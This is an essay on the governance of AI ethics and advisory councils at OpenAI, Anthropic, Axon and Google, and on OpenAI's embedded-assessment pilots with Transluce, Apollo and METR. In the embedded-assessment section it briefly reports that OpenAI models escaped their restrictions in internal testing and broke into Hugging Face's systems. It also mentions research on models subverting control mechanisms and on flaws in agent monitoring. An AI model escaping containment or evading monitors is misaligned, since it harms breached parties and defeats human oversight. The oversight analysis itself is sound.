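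Sociologists were studying gaps between organisations' official structures and their actual work long before AI companies had ethics principles. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt departments, programmes and professions partly because society regards them as proper. Doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it improves the work. When the official structure gets in the way of the work, the organisation loosens the connection between them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It keeps goals vague, inspects little and leaves individuals to sort out problems informally. In one of their examples, hospitals tried to ignore information on cure rates.

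Another of Meyer and Rowan's examples, the professional consultant, is close to an advisory council. Consultants can bring "external blessings" to an organisation even when nobody can justify hiring them by a gain in productivity. Meyer and Rowan also noted that using accepted techniques displays responsibility and helps protect an organisation against claims of negligence, which a company facing lawsuits would value.

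Decoupling can happen without anyone planning it. In Meyer and Rowan's account, people inside and outside the organisation sustain it through confidence and good faith. A product manager at a frontier lab could be sincerely glad that the company has a council of psychologists and never think to consult it.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) applied a later version of the theory, by Bromley and Powell, to ethics work in technology companies. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy contributes little to its stated goal. Pressure for transparency has made unkept policies look like a moral failure, and means-ends decoupling has become more common. If OpenAI never formed its Frontier Risk Council, that would be policy-practice decoupling. A council that met every month but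 never changed anything important would be an example of means-ends decoupling, even if its published terms looked excellent.

### Six features of a council that can influence decisions

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes in detail the choices a company faces when setting up such a board. It defines an ethics board broadly enough to include Meta's Oversight Board and committees of employees, and it judges each choice by whether it would reduce large-scale harm from AI. It argues that no single design suits every company. Five of the six features below draw mainly on this paper and on Axon's experience, and the sixth, the duty to respond, draws on a later paper.

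1. A duty to consult. A company with this duty has to ask even when it expects an unwelcome answer. Schuett and colleagues regard the decision to release a model as one of the most important points at which to intervene, so a council that hears of a product afterwards has missed its best chance.
2. Access to unreleased plans. Outside advisers depend heavily on what the company shows them. Schuett and colleagues warn that it may, intentionally or not, withhold information, deliver it late or hide it in long documents. They advise boards to cross-check several sources, including a few trusted employees.
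3. Some control of the agenda. If only the company can call a meeting, members cannot respond properly to an emergency. They also cannot raise a subject that the company would rather avoid.
4. A right to publish. Advisers cannot force a company to act, but they can publish their advice and let the public react.
5. Secure membership. Schuett and colleagues would allow a board to lose a member involuntarily only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking its code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. They also think a board is more independent if it appoints its own later members.
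6. A duty to respond. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want AI developers to publish which of an outside evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, with a plan, and then to report their progress. Their subject is evaluation, but the same duty would suit a council.

OpenAI has come close to the last of these at least once. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed how the company had assessed its gpt-oss models. METR (2025) wrote that OpenAI's own documentation set out which of the recommendations it had applied, and why. But OpenAI was less willing to let METR describe its response in full. While discussing how OpenAI had followed up on one recommendation, METR had compared a published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to delete the reference to the draft because it considered such drafts confidential.

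### How the bodies score

"None found" in the table means that no announcement or report located mentions the feature, though a private agreement could include it. The last row is included for comparison and covers the outside evaluators OpenAI admitted in November 2026, who test models and are not an advisory council.

| Body | Duty to consult | Access to unreleased plans | Control of agenda | Right to publish | Secure membership | Duty to respond |
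|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ATEAC | None found | Planned | None found | Partly | No | None found |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, once a product was public | Unknown | Axon did respond, but no standing duty found |
| OpenAI's well-being council | None found | Partly | Unknown | None found | Unknown | None found |
| Anthropic's economic council | None found | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | None found |
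| Anthropic's national security council | None found | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None found |
| AGMAI | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes, except confidential material | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | None found | Partly | Partly | Yes, with redactions | Partly | None found |

Of the councils that companies convened, Axon's board was the strongest. Axon promised to consult it and showed it products in development, and the members chose to focus on AI. There seem to be no published rules for removing members. But Axon failed to consult the board in the most important case, the Taser drones. The operating principles set no penalty for this, and the members could only resign.

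ATEAC lasted nine days. Google had planned to give it access to a draft policy at the first meeting, but Google chose that subject. Google also promised a report on the discussions. Bryson could write about the draft afterwards, which suggests that the confidentiality rules were loose.

On these terms, OpenAI's well-being council is more like ATEAC than Axon's board. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings but didn't say which decisions the members would consider. The members saw the plan for adult mode only after the company had decided on it, so their access gave them little chance to influence the decision.

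The six features are a poor test of Anthropic's economists, who mainly help choose what the company studies. They can suggest a better survey question without a protected right to publish. The low score would matter more if they had to advise on whether Anthropic should slow a release because of job losses.

Almost nothing is public about the terms of Anthropic's national security council. Richard Fontaine's seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust gives him a formal route to power that the ten other founding members lack.

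AGMAI's strengths and weaknesses are the opposite of those of Axon's board. The mathematicians control its agenda, website and membership because they claimed that control themselves, but only a company can grant them access or take on a duty to consult them and respond. Schuett and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which an external board is more independent but may take longer to get information and understand how the company works. None of the bodies in the table has avoided this trade-off.

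If a company does not mention a duty to consult its council or respond to its advice, that is moderate evidence that no such duty exists, because announcing one would reassure the regulators and customers whom the council's launch is likely to reach. Silence about what advisers can see is much weaker evidence that they lack access, because no company would publish a list of the secret plans it shows them.

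### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside an AI company, usually on its premises, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. Interest in these assessments grew after OpenAI models escaped their restrictions during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic committed his company to hosting such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed in September 2026, promising "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

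The assessors OpenAI named on 16 November do have access to unreleased work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to give its staff six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to study whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them.

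Control of the agenda varies. METR can set its own priorities within one very large training run, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work.

The right to publish is the best developed of the six features. Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Apollo accepted a similar rule, but OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

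These terms are much better than the ones OpenAI was offering five months earlier. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. By September the company was drafting general rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time to fix findings before publication, a delay similar to the one Axon's board accepted.

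The assessors' tenure is less secure. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The assessments run for fixed periods, and a more complete one by Transluce is planned for early 2027. Transluce takes no payment, so OpenAI cannot use a fee as leverage, but it could still decline to invite Transluce back.

The published terms do not appear to require OpenAI to wait for the assessors' findings before it releases a model, or to answer their recommendations. Transluce can take disputes about access and redactions to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings. That committee can stop a release, so the assessors report to people with more power than any council member. Charnock and colleagues had asked for more: continuous assessment, public reports at least quarterly,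 and reasons whenever a developer refuses a request for information. OpenAI has not promised reasons under Transluce's terms, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

Critics thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it broke the pledge.

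OpenAI has let outsiders who see unreleased work complain publicly about refusals, so access to such work is a weaker excuse for the well-being council's thin terms. But an evaluator's finding does little for the public unless someone publishes it, whereas a psychologist's advice about a draft message can be fully effective in private.

The assessors' better terms don't prove that OpenAI has purer motives for this programme. Altman made his pledge after an alarming incident and a rival's promise, and OpenAI has linked the programme to commitments it made under a White House accord. The right to publish makes the assessments more convincing, and so more reassuring. Assessors can also find real faults. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

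### The case for stakeholder management

Experts had already advised OpenAI informally on parental controls, so it did not need a public council for that. The council's launch added a list of names and credentials that could reassure regulators. On the same day, Altman announced plans to allow erotica for adults, apparently without consulting any council members.

Managing stakeholders is clearly one purpose of Anthropic's national security council. The company's description of the council's job includes gaining access to customers, which is a form of stakeholder management.

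A council can do harm if people mistake it for a safeguard. Schuett and colleagues point out that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board's work. If OpenAI's engineers checked a feature less carefully because they assumed the psychologists had reviewed it, when the psychologists had only heard about it, teenagers would be worse off than with no council.

The weak point in this case is that a company could appoint prominent members either to influence decisions or to manage stakeholders. Schuett and colleagues note that "celebrities" add glamour, which a company can use for publicity. They also argue that directors and managers take senior people more seriously, which matters most for boards that can only advise. A former acting defence secretary impresses customers and also knows how the Pentagon works. Most of OpenAI's psychologists seem too little known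 to add glamour, although a regulator would care more about their credentials than their fame.

A company can also want advice without promising to listen, just as managers often hire consultants without accepting any duty to answer them. OpenAI introduced its council to the product teams, which is consistent with wanting its advice. The six features therefore measure whether a company has bound itself to hear advice it does not want, rather than whether it sincerely wants advice. The published terms of the newer company councils bind companies only weakly.

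### The case for influence

Advice often works best in private, as Axon's board members believed. The public usually learns of private advice only when a company rejects it and somebody leaks the story, as happened with adult mode. Outsiders therefore probably hear about a larger share of the failures than of the successes.

This argument could also be used to defend a council that has no influence. If influential councils and useless ones both leave no trace, the lack of a trace is not evidence for either view. It is only a reason for outsiders to put less weight on the few cases they have heard about.

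There is better evidence that a narrow expert can change more details than a general ethicist. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics inside technology companies. They had little authority over products and often depended on personal relationships, but they made progress when they could present an ethical concern as a matter of regulatory compliance or product quality. A psychologist who tells OpenAI that an alert will frighten parents is making an argument about quality. The product team can act on that right away, but it would have to give up its goal to satisfy an ethicist who says the product should not exist.

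The interviews also suggest a limit to this kind of success. Ahlawat and colleagues used the phrase "minimum viable ethics" for a narrow practice that struggles with any moral question separate from compliance or quality. The well-being council's record fits this description so far. OpenAI says it accepted experts' suggestions on the tone of its alerts, but it overrode the council's objection that erotic chat could make adults dependent. These are only two decisions at one company, though, and the study covered employees, who have less public standing than a council and far more daily contact with product teams.

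Axon's board complicates the comparison. It had a broad ethical remit within policing, yet it won arguments about details and about whether a feature should exist, as when Axon withdrew its tool for capturing social media posts. The board knew about products early and could publish, and these better terms may explain its success as well as its members' expertise does.

### Councils that serve both purposes

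A university may hire a Nobel laureate for prestige, another of Meyer and Rowan's examples, and still get a scientist. Similarly, a company's communications department may want a council for its list of respected names while a product team wants it to answer questions. In that case, the council has no single intended purpose.

The purposes also depend on each other. A council reassures a regulator only while the regulator believes the company listens to the council. Even a company that cares only about appearances therefore has reason to accept some advice, preferably advice that requires little sacrifice. For example, both this company and one that values its advisers would benefit from better wording for a parental alert.

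### The power to embarrass

Companies give a council leverage over them when they publicise it. Schuett and colleagues list ways a board without binding powers can still put pressure on a company, such as publishing its decisions or threatening to resign. A resignation does more harm to the company if the members are well respected and the launch was widely publicised. Axon learned this when members of its ethics board resigned over its plan for Taser drones. OpenAI may have learned a similar lesson in March 2026, when the warning about adult mode reached the press.

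This power works only if members are willing to use it and the public notices. Two names disappeared from OpenAI's page about the well-being council without public explanation, and the company seems to have faced no consequences. Advisers may also have signed confidentiality agreements, or may be unwilling to risk their access and the company's goodwill. Schuett and colleagues conclude that most of a board's value depends on its members and their willingness and ability to pursue its mission. A company that wants a quiet council can choose members who are unlikely to speak out.

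After the adult mode story leaked, OpenAI had a reason to show the council fewer unfinished plans. If it did, the members gained influence over one decision but lost some over later ones. Resigning has the same drawback to a greater degree, because members who leave no longer advise the company at all.

The embedded assessors have a similar power, but they can use it without having to leave or leak anything. Transluce can report that OpenAI refused a request, and Apollo can report that it would not confirm a finding. A company could give its council the same right, so that members could publish, say once a year, which requests for information the company had turned down, and keep their seats.
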